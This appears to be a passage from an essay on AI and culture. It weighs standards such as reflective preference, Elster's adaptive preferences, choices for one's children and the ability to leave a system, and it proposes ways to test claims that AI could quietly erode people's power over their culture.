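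Some defenders of AI art accuse its critics of elitism, saying that hostility to it protects people who could afford training and equipment. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) lend this some support in *Dream Machine*, where they write that technical skill has been the bottleneck in creative work for a century and is now becoming a utility. A teenager with a decent graphics card can make images that once required a studio.

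But creators' attitudes to AI are mixed. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite a survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, in which 86 percent of 16,000 creators used generative AI. They also report that 88 percent of responses submitted through the British government's consultation website called for AI companies to license all the work they use, which is mainly a demand for permission and payment. The people with most to lose, such as composers of background music, are not an elite.

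### Standards that leave taste alone

A critic can avoid dictating taste by asking what people want on reflection. The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that only people who know two pleasures well can say which is better. A researcher could apply this by asking people, a month after a particular evening, whether they were glad they had spent it as they did. The answers would separate regretted hours from valued ones without anyone else judging what they watched.

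But people may give respectable answers instead of honest ones. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Read and colleagues, people chose highbrow films more often for later in the week than for the same night. Their choices for later in the week might show what they valued or only what they thought they ought to watch. And if culture shapes people's wants, it also shapes what they approve of when they reflect.

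The philosopher Jon Elster focused on how people come to want things. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he described adaptive preferences, which people form when they unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a town's last amateur choir closes and its members say that they prefer singing with an AI. To test whether this preference is adaptive, someone could reopen the choir, pay for six months of rehearsals and see who stays. If some members still chose the AI after trying both, their preference would not be due to the choir being unavailable.

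Elster's standard can condemn too many changes in what people want. A fifty-year-old who no longer longs to be a ballet dancer may have adapted and be happier for it. The standard also misses much of what Kulveit fears. The fox couldn't reach the grapes, but a person with an AI companion, a music generator and endless stories has more options than anyone before. Persuasion and habit could change what that person wants without removing any of those options.

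Another standard asks whether people would choose the same culture for their children. In a 2024 Harris Poll of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 27, 45 percent said they would not let their own child have a smartphone before high school. They had grown up with smartphones, so nobody could accuse them of not understanding the product. They could also answer without having to justify their own habits.

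But parents can be wrong about culture too. In the 1940s and 1950s, some American parents helped burn comic books. Parents also keep children from things that are fine for adults, such as wine, so a parent's refusal may show only that something is unsuitable for children. A better version of this test would be what people hope their children will enjoy at thirty.

The last standard is whether people could leave the system or change it, regardless of whether they enjoy it. Researchers would measure how hard it is to switch, whether alternatives exist, and whether complaints from users alter the product. Switching was hard for the students who would have paid for TikTok to disappear from their university, however much they used the app. Users' contentment doesn't distort the result, because whether they are able to leave doesn't depend on whether they want to.

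A system can be hard to leave without being bad. Hardly anyone can give up their native language, and few people feel oppressed by it. Judging a system by how hard it is to leave would also miss people who could leave easily but have learned never to want to. This standard measures people's power over culture, which Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose, much more than it measures whether the culture is good.

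It could still make the self-concealment claim testable. Every year, researchers could pay several hundred heavy users of AI to spend a month getting their entertainment, advice and company from people instead, and record what this cost and what they couldn't find. If the cost kept rising while users remained just as satisfied with AI, they would be losing the ability to leave and not noticing it, as Sahoo predicts. If the cost stayed level, their satisfaction would be much better evidence that nothing was wrong.
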